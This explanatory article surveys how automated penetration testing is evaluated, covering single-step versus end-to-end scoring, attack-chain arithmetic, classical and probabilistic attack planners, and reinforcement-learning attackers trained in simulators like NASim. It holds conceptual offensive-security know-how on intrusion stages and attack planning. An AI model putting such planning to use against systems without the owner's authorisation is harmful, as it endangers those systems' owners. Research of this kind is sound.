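# Automated penetration testing with AI: single-step and end-to-end evaluation of attack planning

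## What is being tested: attack steps, attack chains and success scores

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. Testers try to break in, within limits set by the owner, to show the owner which weaknesses a real intruder could use and how far those weaknesses would let the intruder get. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its guide to security testing that most penetration tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses, on one machine or several, that together give more access than any single weakness would.

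Penetration testing is slow and needs experts. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of penetration testing with large language models, puts the price of one full assessment at 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars. Automated penetration testing uses software to do some or all of this work. *Automated Penetration Testing* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2024) found that researchers use the term in different ways and that most earlier work dealt only with attack planning, the part of a penetration test that involves choosing which attack action to take next. Two programs that both "automate penetration testing" may therefore have passed very different tests.

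### The stages of an intrusion

A fictional office has three machines, or hosts: a web server that faces the internet, an accountant's workstation behind it on the internal network, and a file server that holds the payroll records and accepts connections only from staff workstations. The testers start outside with only the company's web address, and their agreed objective is to read the payroll file.

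They begin with reconnaissance, finding out which machines respond, what software each one runs and where that software might be weak. They gain first access with an exploit, a technique that uses a weakness to gain access or rights. The exploit lets them run commands on the web server under an account with few rights. Next they turn that account into an administrator's, a step called privilege escalation. As administrators, they open a protected file and find a password that also works on the accountant's workstation. Logging in there is lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised host to others on the same network. They then move laterally to the file server, where they reach the objective by reading the payroll file.

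Real tests seldom follow such a straight line. NIST's scheme has four phases (planning, discovery, attack and reporting), with a loop from attack back to discovery because each foothold can expose machines and data that the testers could not see before. If testers cannot exploit one weakness, NIST advises trying another. NIST also accepts that there are many ways to group the actions. *Penetration Testing*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, for instance, puts lateral movement and data theft together under "post-exploitation".

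### Simulators, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

A simulator could model the office network as data. Each host would be a row in a table recording its software, its connections and the attacker's current rights on it. An attack would be a rule that changes the table. For example, if the attacker can reach the web server and the server has a certain flaw, the rule might change "no access" to "limited access" with probability 0.8. Because no real software runs, an attack is easy to repeat, but its result is whatever the designer wrote into the rule. Skandylas and Asplund name NASim and CybORG as the most common simulators in earlier research, and they caution that exploits may behave differently on real networks.

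A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained puzzle that uses real software. The player proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. A designer might hide a flag on the office's web server and leave out the other two machines. Many CTFs resemble office networks even less. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 19 papers on attack software driven by language models and found benchmarks with puzzles in cryptography, forensics and reverse engineering. They point out that working penetration testers spend more of their effort on misconfigured systems and known weaknesses.

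A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defence exercises. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why his team at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had moved from CTFs to ranges. A CTF usually has no more than a handful of Linux machines, on a flat network where every machine can reach every other. A range can have firewalls between its parts, several operating systems, false leads, and clues on one machine that matter only on another. Its designers can also check for effects in the network, such as whether data left it, whereas a CTF checks for a string. Ranges cost far more to build, and Ghanem suspected that good ones were scarce because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks.

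### Three meanings of "step"

In work on simulators, a step is one decision. The attack planner picks an action, the program updates its table, and the planner picks again. Language-model agents are large language models that issue commands and read the output in a loop. Papers on these agents often use "step" in the same sense when they limit the length of a run. Happe and Cito found limits of 15 to 60 steps, counted in commands or rounds.

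Benchmark designers often use "step" to mean a whole exploit or task. In Happe and Cito's "single-step atomic test-cases", for example, the step may be the entire job of gaining administrator rights on one machine, which may take an agent dozens of commands.

In a long cyber range, a step is usually a milestone, meaning an intermediate result that the designers chose in advance, such as "has administrator rights on the web server". The office intrusion might take seven decisions in a simulator and a hundred commands on real machines. A benchmark designer could split it into three separate tasks, and a range designer could mark five milestones. The size of a "30-step attack" is therefore unclear unless the paper defines a step. Happe and Cito found no common vocabulary for sub-tasks in the papers they reviewed.

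A single-step evaluation tests one decision, exploit or self-contained task in isolation. An end-to-end evaluation requires the agent to carry an intrusion from a stated starting position to a final objective without help.

The agent's starting position and objective both determine what its success shows. Ghanem said in early 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker already had initial access, which practitioners call an assumed breach. In the office example, the agent would start on the accountant's workstation, so its success would not show whether it could have got in through the web server. Peng and colleagues classify some benchmarks with only one host as "end-to-end" because the agent must go from no access to control of that host, but these benchmarks do not test lateral movement. A realistic network does not guarantee full coverage either. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark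 built on cyber ranges, covers web exploitation and post-exploitation but not the full range of attacks.

Testing steps separately can help locate the weak skill if an agent fails at the payroll file, and it lets evaluators repeat each task under the same conditions. But to isolate a task, they must supply its starting state. If they hand the agent the accountant's password and ask it to log in to the workstation, they have already done the harder part, which was to notice the password in a file on another machine and realise where it might work. Peng and colleagues make this objection to stage-by-stage benchmarks in general, arguing that separating the stages cuts off the information that a real attack carries from one stage to the next.

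### How much of the attack, and how finely scored

Evaluators choose how much of an attack to test and how finely to score the result. Short and long tests both exist in pass-or-fail and partial-credit versions. Readers easily confuse the two choices because short tests are usually scored pass-or-fail and long ones with partial credit.

An ordinary CTF is short and scored pass or fail. The grader compares the submitted string with the flag, which is simple and leaves little room for dispute. An agent that stopped one command short of the flag gets the same zero as one that never found the weakness.

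An agent can also earn partial credit on a short puzzle. Cybench, a benchmark made from competition CTFs, has an optional mode that breaks a puzzle into questions, such as which files contain account credentials, and gives the agent credit for each correct answer. Happe and Cito object that the questions also guide the agent, so this mode changes the performance it is meant to measure.

For long attacks, the same set of runs can give both a binary score and a partial score. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts (the binary score) and completed an average of 22 steps (the partial score).

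Neither score can replace the other. A binary result on the office network would show whether anyone read the payroll file, which is what the company cares about. Partial credit would show where the failed attempts stopped, but it depends on the designers' list of milestones. Happe and Cito note that such lists treat an attack as a single sequence, while real attacks branch. An agent that obtained the accountant's password without ever becoming administrator of the web server would miss a milestone and still reach the file. Happe and Cito recommend defining sub-tasks by the result achieved rather than the tool used, which at least means an agent doesn't lose credit for using an unexpected command. All 19 papers in their review reported binary success, but only six also analysed sub-tasks.

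### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack consists of n steps in a fixed order. Each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ends the attempt. The probability of completing all n steps is p^n. The probability of completing at least k steps is p^k, so the average number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p^n.

| Success per step (p) | Finishes 5 steps | Finishes 32 steps | Average steps completed out of 32 |
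|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 52% | 23.3 |

On these assumptions, an agent that succeeds at 90% of isolated tasks would finish a 32-step chain about once in thirty attempts. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.98 makes completion about fifteen times as likely, while average progress grows less than threefold. A binary score on a long test can therefore stay near zero through much of an agent's improvement and then rise steeply, even if the underlying skill improves gradually.

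The formula is a useful baseline but predicts poorly, because hardly any real intrusion meets its assumptions. The most obvious departure is that agents can retry. If the agent may try each step twice, and the tries are independent, a step with p = 0.90 succeeds 99% of the time and the 32-step chain succeeds 72% of the time, up from 3%. Restarting the whole attack helps less, since ten independent attempts at 3% each give about a 29% chance of at least one success. Evaluators call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and it is easy to mistake for the success rate of a single run. Both calculations depend heavily on the tries being independent, but an agent that failed because it does not know a technique will probably fail again.

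Alternative routes also raise the attacker's odds of success. The office's file server might have both an unpatched flaw and a reused password, and the attacker needs only one of them. Happe and Cito describe real penetration tests as graphs in which several paths can lead to the same compromised machine. They cite Happe's earlier work, in which language models kept taking the same easy path through a practice machine with several weaknesses, so the researchers switched to a separate machine for each class of weakness. When several routes are available, the result depends heavily on the easiest one, and multiplying the difficulty of every weakness in the network would give the wrong answer.

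Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect and can make the formula overestimate how many attempts finish. If 31 steps each have a success rate of 0.99 and one has a rate of 0.10, the average is 0.96, and the formula predicts that 29% of attempts will finish. Only 7% do, because 90% of the attempts that reach the hard step fail there. An average over many isolated tasks can hide such a step.

Steps can also depend on one another. Happe and Cito mention exploits that sometimes crash their target, which closes every route through that machine. A stolen administrator password makes several later steps easy at once. Differences between networks also produce dependence. If p is 0.99 on half of the networks in a test and 0.91 on the other half, the average is still 0.95, but agents will finish 39% of the 32-step chains instead of 19%, with nearly all the successes on the easier networks.

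The same difficulty arises in research on AI agents outside security. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version of the chain formula. If an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replied that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this. Tasks of unequal difficulty, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, because successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones.

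Zhao's remedy is to run the same task repeatedly and measure how often two runs both succeed. If runs of a task tend to succeed or fail together, much of the variation in success comes from differences between tasks. The remedy has its own assumptions, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for more time. Success rates by task length cannot test this assumption, and intrusions fit it badly. In the office intrusion, getting from the workstation to the payroll file in the last hour takes different work from finding out what the web server runs in the first.

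## 2005 to 2015: attack planning as search over a modelled network

In the late 1990s, security researchers began to draw the possible attacks on a network as a graph. In a typical attack graph, each node represents a stage of the attack, such as "controls the web server", and each arrow represents an action that moves the attacker from one stage to the next. Any path from the starting node to the objective is a complete attack.

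Complete attack graphs grow very quickly. If the model records only which hosts the attacker controls, a network of 20 hosts has 2^20 possible states, about a million, and each additional host doubles the number. *Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning* (Harp, Gohde and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier method that took two hours to build the graph for two servers behind a firewall and an attacker with eight exploits.

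Harp and colleagues used planning software from AI research, which can find a path through the graph without building all of it. Their planner found attacks on a small web-based system in five seconds or less. In a second paper, *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning* (Boddy, Gohde and colleagues, 2005), the same team acknowledged that they had not compared the two methods directly. Planning is also an easier task, since a planner can stop at the first complete attack, while a full graph has to include them all.

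### Facts, actions and goals

In classical planning, an action taken in a given state always has the same result. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026) gives the standard definition of a classical planning problem as a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the state each action leads to, an initial state and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. Attack planners usually take the problem as input written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In PDDL, a state is a list of facts, and each fact fills in a template called a predicate, such as "the attacker controls host X".

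A smaller version of the earlier office network has only the web server and the accountant's workstation, with the tester's laptop outside. The initial state has five facts. The tester controls the laptop, the laptop can reach the web server, the web server can reach the workstation, the web server runs a flawed web application, and the workstation runs a flawed file-sharing service. The goal is a single fact, that the tester controls the workstation.

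The model has two actions, one exploit for each flaw. The preconditions of each exploit are that the tester controls a source host, the source can reach the target, and the target runs the flawed program. The effect is that the tester controls the target. At the start, only the web exploit is possible. The plan is to exploit the web application from the laptop, which gives the tester control of the web server and so meets the preconditions of the second exploit, and then to exploit the file-sharing service from the web server, which reaches the goal. If the owner patches either program or blocks the connection between the two hosts, no plan exists.

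Realistic models have thousands of possible actions, so the planner needs a way to choose among them. Metric-FF, the planner used in much of this work, estimates how far each state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything. It then moves greedily towards states with lower estimates. This is fast but can get stuck. If it does, Metric-FF switches to a slower search that will find a plan if there is one.

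### An insider in a modelled office

Boddy and colleagues used Metric-FF to plan attacks by Bob, a fictional employee who wants to read a secret document. Their model had four hosts, a firewall between two parts of the network, an ordinary user and an administrator. It also had rooms, locks and keys, because an insider can attack in person as well as over the network. The model used 124 predicates and 56 actions.

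In the first plan, Bob captures the administrator's password as it crosses the network, then uses it to give himself access to the document. The researchers changed the firewall to block this attack and ran the planner again. In the second plan, Bob walks into a colleague's office and reads the document over his shoulder. The researchers removed Bob's access to the office, and the planner found a third attack. After seven attacks it found no more, so the researchers made the administrator a second insider, and the planner found two more.

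The nine plans had 18 to 44 steps and took 0.67 to 4.77 seconds to find. The steps are small (sitting down at a computer, entering a user name and entering a password count as three), so the plan lengths are not comparable with the 32 steps of AISI's corporate range.

Planning time grew steeply with the size of the model. Before searching, Metric-FF makes a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects it could apply to. An action that involves nine objects, with three candidates for each, produces 3^9 = 19,683 copies. Boddy and colleagues split such actions into smaller ones, but the number of copies still rose quickly as they added objects:

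| Objects in the model | Copies of actions | Time to find a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 7,433 | 0.64 seconds |
| 134 | 22,102 | 2.13 seconds |
| 172 | 62,074 | 6.73 seconds |
| 231 | 199,932 | 157 seconds |

Much of the last jump came from the test machine running out of memory. Informal estimates in the paper suggest that a real-world model would need to be about ten times larger than the one built for the study.

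Boddy and colleagues note that a plan for an attack was either possible or not, with no measure of how likely it was to work. A result of "no plan" is strong within the model, because Metric-FF's slower search rules out every sequence of the modelled actions. It is much weaker evidence about a real office, which may have a weakness that nobody modelled.

### From a plan to running exploits

*Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013; first presented in 2010) described a system that connected a planner to Core Impact, a commercial penetration-testing tool from Core Security. A converter turned the tool's exploits into PDDL actions and its information about the network into facts. Either Metric-FF or SGPlan, a planner that splits a problem into smaller ones and combines the solutions, then searched for a plan. Core Impact executed the plan against the target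 network.

Exploits often work only on a particular version of an operating system, so the model had to be detailed. The tool had about 700 exploits, of which almost 300 worked remotely. Each remote exploit needed a separate action for every system it supported, which made about 1,800 actions. Each exploit also had a running time, measured in Core Security's test lab, and the planner tried to minimise the total time of the attack.

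One sample plan reached its target through four intermediate machines. Only five of its 19 steps were exploits, and the rest recorded changes such as a new connection or a newly compromised host.

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues tested how well the approach scaled by varying the numbers of machines, intermediate machines on the way to the target, exploits and goals. They report that it scaled to hundreds of machines and exploits, whereas a 2005 review they cite found that most attack-graph methods handled fewer than 20 hosts. Much of the large-scale testing used a network simulator. They caution that a plan reaches its goal only if every action succeeds, and that even well-tested exploits sometimes fail.

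Researchers still rarely ran their plans on real networks. *HARMer* (2020), a later paper on automated attacks, found that automated attack tools used only a few of the proposed planning methods, and that others had never been applied to a real network.

The larger limitation was that Lucangeli Obes and colleagues assumed someone had gathered a full description of the network before planning began. Skandylas and Asplund therefore class this type of PDDL planner as white-box testing, in which the tester knows the system's components in advance. In the office example, the planner's input would include what the workstation runs before the tester had got past the web server.

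### Putting a probability on each exploit

Core Security's product dealt with missing information by first scanning the whole network, then planning against the configuration that looked most likely. The scanning took time and generated a lot of traffic, and because scans are imperfect, the chosen configuration could still be wrong.

*An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013; first appeared in 2011) gives each exploit a probability of success p and an expected running time t. It proves that if several independent exploits lead to the same result, the attacker minimises expected time by trying them in order of t/p, lowest first. Suppose one exploit takes 10 seconds and works half the time, while another takes 4 seconds and works 10% of the time. Their ratios are 20 and 40, so the slower exploit should go first. The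 expected time is then 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 seconds, compared with 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 seconds in the other order. The chance that at least one works is 55% in either order.

With this rule as a building block, they planned attacks on networks of up to 1,000 hosts, while a general-purpose probabilistic planner had managed only very small cases. But the speed depends on treating exploits as independent, and they often aren't. If two exploits both fail whenever a certain memory protection is on, the failure of one makes it more likely that the other will fail too.

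### Hidden configurations and belief updates

In his doctoral thesis, *Automated Attack Planning*, Sarraute (2013) argues that uncertainty should be modelled as part of the network's state rather than as part of the exploit. The attacker is uncertain whether an exploit will work because that depends on the target's configuration, which is hidden.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard way to model decisions of this kind. It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the probability of each new state after an action, the probability of each observation, the rewards, and an initial belief, which assigns a probability to every state. The attacker updates the belief after each observation. A solution to the POMDP is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action to maximise expected total reward.

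Suppose the tester thinks there is a 20% chance that the workstation is vulnerable. A scan is correct 90% of the time, whether or not the workstation is vulnerable. A positive result can come from a vulnerable workstation (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) or from a false alarm (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). After a positive scan, the probability that the workstation is vulnerable is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. After a negative scan, it is about 3%.

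The scan is worth doing only if it raises the expected reward. Suppose control of the workstation earns 100 points and an exploit attempt loses 10. Trying the exploit straight away has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points. If the tester scans first and attacks only after a positive result, which happens 26% of the time, the expected value is about 15.4 points minus the points deducted for the scan. Scanning first is therefore better only if the deduction is less than about 5.4 points.

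*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012) applied this approach to penetration testing. In its model, scanning a given configuration always produces the same result, but several configurations may produce the same one, so a scan rules out some configurations and leaves others possible.

Their main example has two exploits that a single protection mechanism can defeat. After a scan shows that the first program's port is open, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working. If the attacker tries the first exploit and it fails, the protection is probably on, and the second exploit's chance drops to about 5%. With a reward of 100 for success and 10 deducted for each attempt, the second exploit's expected value falls from 10 to −5, so the best policy is to give up on this pair and try something else. The model with independent probabilities would leave the second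 exploit's chance unchanged after the first one failed.

To set the planner's initial belief, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann assumed that the tester knew every machine's configuration at the last test, then estimated which software updates users had probably installed since. They describe this update model as reasonable but not realistic. They also assumed that the tester knew the network's layout and firewall rules, so their planner dealt only with uncertainty about the machines.

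### Solving the problem one machine at a time

Their two-exploit example needs 20 states for one machine, including one for giving up. Without that state, ten such machines would have 19^10 combinations, about six trillion. A belief must assign a probability to each, so an exact solution for a large network is infeasible.

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann therefore used POMDPs only for attacks on single machines and combined the results in four levels:

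1. Split the network at its choke points, the subnetworks that an attacker must cross to reach what lies behind them.
2. Within each piece, compare the possible paths to each valuable subnetwork.
3. Within each subnetwork, choose which machine to attack first.
4. Solve the attack on each single machine as a POMDP, and store the answer for reuse.

The calculation runs backwards from the valuable machines. In the office, the accountant's workstation may hold nothing of interest, but it is worth attacking because the payroll file behind it is valuable. The shortcuts can miss better attacks. For instance, the third level commits to one machine, when it might be better to try the most reliable exploit on every machine first. If the values calculated for single machines are not too high, the combined estimate isn't either.

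The test network had an internet-facing area, a sensitive area and a user area, with one machine worth 9,000 points and another worth 5,000. Most scans and exploits deducted 10 points. On networks small enough to solve as one POMDP, the shortcut's expected reward was 1.96% lower than the full solution's on average and 14.1% lower at worst. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, planning always took less than 37 seconds.

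The quality comparison covered networks of up to six machines, and the average loss rose with network size, reaching 4.37% at six machines. The speed result comes from much larger networks, where nobody could compute the best possible reward. The paper left open whether its method beat Core Security's existing approach of scanning everything and then planning. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still described that comparison as uncertain seven years later.

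### Hoffmann's map of the models

Hoffmann, who wrote Metric-FF and had advised Core Security, organised these approaches into a grid in *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015). The grid classifies them by how they treat uncertainty and what their actions can do. Some cells had no published model at the time, and Hoffmann proposed two new models.

| Uncertainty | Each action is a hop to another host | The attacker can gain access but never lose it | Actions can have any effect |
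|---|---|---|---|
| None | Core Security's PDDL planner | Many attack graphs | The 2005 insider planner |
| Whether an exploit works | Hoffmann's proposal | A 2014 attack-graph model | None named |
| Hidden configurations | Hoffmann's proposal | None named | The 2012 POMDP planner |

The top-left cell is simple because, if each action is a hop and there is one target host, planning amounts to finding the shortest path through a graph, which Dijkstra's algorithm can do. Hoffmann thought that using a general planner helped Core Security mainly by saving development time and adding flexibility.

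Hoffmann also found a problem in the middle row. If an exploit has a 30% chance of success on every attempt, a planner can repeat it until it works, but on a real host without the necessary flaw, the exploit would fail every time. He solved this by letting the planner use each exploit only once on each host.

Expected reward gave a finer score than whether a plan was found, but Hoffmann doubted that users would know how to set the rewards, and the results depend heavily on them. He suggested giving each type of attacker a budget and measuring the probability of reaching the target within it. This probability is easier to interpret, but it still applies only to the modelled network.

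Hoffmann's ideal was a program that attacked as a human hacker would, and he listed several obstacles. The models had no defender who could respond, partly because modelling the attacker alone was hard. His technical models left out deceiving people, although the 2005 insider planner had included some deception. Guessing a password takes common sense that a planner lacks. He called the question of how to obtain a realistic initial belief "still wide open".

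The 2012 POMDP model has no action for obtaining passwords, such as the one stolen in the office intrusion. Its designers suggest adding a direct connection from the machine where the attacker finds a password to the machine it opens. The modeller would then have done the hardest part of that intrusion by hand.

Most PDDL planners still need a person to write the model, according to *CVE2AP* (2026), which tries to generate attack models from written descriptions of vulnerabilities. Other researchers have paired planners with language models, as in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025).

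## 2018 to 2025: reinforcement-learning attackers trained in simulators

A planner depends on a description of what each exploit does, and Core Security's planner needed about 1,800 of them. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, Jonathon Schwartz's 2018 thesis at the University of Queensland, argues that these descriptions are hard to keep up to date because software changes and new exploits keep appearing. Keeping them accurate would require repeatedly testing every exploit on a wide range of systems.

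Schwartz instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns from the results which ones earn points. The designer gives the agent a list of actions and a rule for awarding points, but no description of what the actions do.

Reinforcement learning takes a huge number of trials, and real machines are slow. Schwartz timed a scan of one port between two virtual machines at about a quarter of a second and an exploit at three to five seconds. His simulator, NASim (Network Attack Simulator), carried out about 17,000 actions per second on a laptop, even when simulating 480 machines. At those speeds, a million exploit attempts would take about a minute in the simulator and more than a month on the virtual machines.

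Training in a simulator still required some of the modelling that reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid. The agent had no description of what each exploit does, but Schwartz had to write one into the simulator, so the agent was learning the rules he had written.

### Learning the value of an action

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a POMDP in which the agent always knows the current state.

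In the office network, one state might be that the agent controls only the web server. One action might be to attack the workstation. The reward might be 100 points for control of the file server, minus 1 point for every action. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the objective or runs out of actions. As in a POMDP, the agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

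Q-learning, a common method in this work, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in that state. The learning rate α controls the size of each correction. The discount γ makes later rewards count less than immediate ones.

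Suppose the agent has just taken control of the web server, for which it loses 1 point and earns none. Its estimate for that action was 0, and the highest estimate for any action from the new state is 50. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the update moves the estimate towards −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44. The new estimate is 0 + 0.1 × (44 − 0) = 4.4. If this happens again, the estimate rises to 4.4 + 0.1 × (44 − 4.4) = 8.36, and further repeats bring it closer to 44. Small corrections are useful when exploits work only some of the time, because one lucky result has little effect on the estimate.

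Over many episodes, the updates carry value backwards from the objective to the actions that lead to it. If every exploit works, the exploit that takes the file server is worth 100 − 1 = 99 points. The exploit that takes the workstation before it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 99 = 88.1, and the exploit that takes the web server is worth −1 + 0.9 × 88.1 = 78.3. A trained agent therefore attacks the web server because doing so leads to a reward two moves later, and it follows a plan of several moves even though it chooses one action at a time.

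An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value might never try a better one. A common remedy, called ε-greedy, is to choose an action at random with probability ε and to lower ε as training goes on. The simplest form of Q-learning stores its estimates in a table and learns nothing about one state from similar ones. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the state as input and estimates the value of every action. It can therefore estimate values for states it did not encounter in training.

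### Choosing attacks on a single host

Pozdniakov, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Security Audit*, applied Q-learning to one host at a time. Unusually, they trained their agent, AgentPen, on a real Windows 7 machine left vulnerable on purpose. Their model had 18 states, such as "the host has a certain port open", including one that ended the episode in success and one that ended it in failure. The agent could check the operating system, ports and services, run one of three exploits, or try to guess a password.

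Of the three exploits, one gave administrator rights immediately, another gave ordinary user rights, and the third could raise those to administrator rights. After 1,000 episodes, the agent had settled on checking the operating system and then using the two-exploit route. Pozdniakov and colleagues call this the optimal attack because their reward favoured exploits with a good effectiveness rating and a low risk of harming the target. If they had scored only the number of steps, the single exploit would have scored higher.

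In a second set of experiments, a version of the agent that used a neural network learned to attack one host and then broke into another without further training. When the researchers changed the second host so that this attack no longer worked, the agent had to learn again and found a different route.

AgentPen also had help that an intruder would lack. A program on the target reported whether each exploit had worked and restarted services when needed. The researchers saw the program as a safeguard against misuse, since only someone with administrator rights could install it. AgentPen could move on to other hosts after a success, but it attacked each one directly from its own server, so it did not have to use one compromised host to reach the next.

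Takaesu claimed that *Deep Exploit* could choose the right exploit for an open port in as little as one attempt, then attack internal servers through the machine it had compromised. According to its documentation, the tool works with Metasploit, a widely used open-source collection of exploits.

*GAIL-PT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reported better results than the baseline, Deep Exploit, on Metasploitable 2, a practice machine with many deliberate weaknesses. A comparison on one machine tests the choice of exploit but not the move to internal servers. Of the work in this period, this kind of test best fits the label "single-step".

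### Automating one phase

*Raijū* (Pham, Do Hoang and colleagues, 2023) automated only post-exploitation. Its agent started with control of one machine and had three separate goals: to escalate its privileges, to collect password hashes (scrambled versions of stored passwords), and to move to neighbouring machines. Its 99 actions were Metasploit modules, 95 for escalating privileges, two for collecting hashes and two for moving to neighbouring machines. The state had ten entries, including the operating system, the current user's privileges and the number of neighbouring machines found.

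The researchers found training on live machines slow and prone to connection errors. They therefore saved the results of exploits to files and trained the agents on those records, which served as a small simulator with rules taken from real machines. They tested the agents on real Windows 7 and Linux machines in four small networks.

Pham and colleagues compared two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO. In an actor-critic method, an actor uses the policy to choose actions, and a critic estimates how much reward to expect from each state. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward than the critic estimated. A2C is a basic version, and PPO adds a limit on how much each update can change the policy.

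With 200 actions allowed per test, A2C, PPO and an agent that chose at random all achieved privilege escalation in every test on two of the networks. The high action limit helps explain the random agent's perfect score. If only one of the 99 modules worked on a machine, 200 random choices would include it about 87% of the time. If two worked, the choices would include at least one of them about 98% of the time.

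The agents differed more in how many actions they needed. On the other two networks, PPO and the random agent needed about five times as many as A2C. A2C also did much better than both at collecting hashes and at lateral movement, where a test counted as successful only if the agent took over every neighbouring machine.

More training did not always help. In a comparison by Pham and colleagues, A2C succeeded at lateral movement in more than 70 of 100 tests after 2,000 training episodes and in none after 8,000. They conclude that A2C becomes less effective with longer training, while PPO stays fairly stable. Anyone training such an agent would therefore need a separate set of tests to decide when to stop.

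### NASim: a network as a list of facts

NASim covers a whole network, but in much less detail. It groups machines into subnetworks in which they can all reach one another, and firewalls limit which services an attacker can reach from outside.

For each machine, the state records whether the agent has compromised it, whether the agent can reach it, and whether each exploitable service is present, absent or unknown. With 16 machines and five services, the state has 16 × 7 = 112 entries. The 80 service entries alone have 3^80 possible combinations, about 10^38, so an agent that stores what it learns in a table can only learn about the tiny fraction of states it visits.

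The state holds what the attacker knows about each machine, which at the start includes nothing about its services. But Schwartz did give the agent every machine's address and the connections between subnetworks. He reasoned that a client who orders a penetration test could provide this information.

The original version has one scan for each machine and one exploit for each service on each machine, so the same network has 16 × 6 = 96 actions. A scan always reveals all of a machine's exploitable services correctly. An exploit has a cost and a success probability, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 by default. It works only if all of these are true:

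- the agent can reach the machine;
- the machine runs the service;
- the firewall allows the traffic;
- a random draw with the exploit's success probability comes out in the agent's favour.

The agent never sees the firewall rules and can infer them only from which exploits succeed and which fail. In this version, a successful exploit compromises the machine completely. Later versions added privilege escalation as a separate step. *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (2022) gives the number of actions as the number of hosts multiplied by the total number of exploits, privilege escalations and scans. Sixteen hosts with five exploits, three privilege escalations and four scans would give 192 actions.

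The reward for an action is the value of any newly compromised machine minus the action's penalty. In Schwartz's experiments, two sensitive machines were worth 10 points each, the others were worth nothing, and every action had a 1-point penalty. An episode counted as solved if the agent compromised both sensitive machines within 500 actions.

This is an end-to-end evaluation by the earlier definition, but only inside the simulation. Getting an exploit to work on a particular machine can take a person hours, but in NASim it is one action with a fixed chance of success. NASim's network generator also makes sure that each subnetwork has at least one machine an attacker can exploit from any connected subnetwork, so a route to the objective always exists.

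NASim has remained in use. As late as 2026, researchers were adapting it to run on graphics processors, in *NASimJax* (2026).

### CyberBattleSim: adding stolen passwords

Microsoft released the simulator CyberBattleSim in 2021. According to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), CyberBattleSim represents a network as a graph of hosts, each with its own services, firewall rules and vulnerabilities. The attacker can run a local or remote exploit or connect to a host, and must specify the action's source and target hosts. An exploit can reveal new hosts or services, raise the attacker's privileges, or produce a password or other credential.

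This is enough to represent the central move of the office intrusion, which NASim's original scans and exploits cannot represent. The agent could run a local exploit on the web server, receive the accountant's password, and use it to connect to the workstation.

In CyberBattleSim, however, the designer decides in advance which vulnerability reveals the password and where the password works. The agent still has to learn when to use it, but it never has to recognise a password in a file full of other text. The original version also had no way for a defending agent to act.

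### How the first NASim agents performed

Schwartz tested three network layouts, each with 16 machines and five exploitable services. One was a single site, one had several connected sites, and the "standard" layout followed the test network from the 2012 POMDP work. In every layout, the agent had to compromise at least three machines to reach both sensitive ones.

Schwartz trained two table-based Q-learning agents and a DQN. One table-based agent explored with ε-greedy, and the other used upper confidence bound (UCB) selection, which adds a bonus to the estimated values of actions the agent has rarely tried. Each agent trained once on each layout for two minutes on a laptop, and Schwartz then ran it 30 times on the same layout. The table shows the share of runs solved and the highest reward in any run.

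| Layout | Random choice | Table, ε-greedy | Table, UCB | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single site | 97%, −49 | 90%, 16 | 97%, 17 | 100%, 17 |
| Several sites | 53%, −177 | 100%, 15 | 97%, 15 | 100%, 16 |
| Standard | 40%, −98 | 100%, 16 | 97%, 16 | 100%, 16 |

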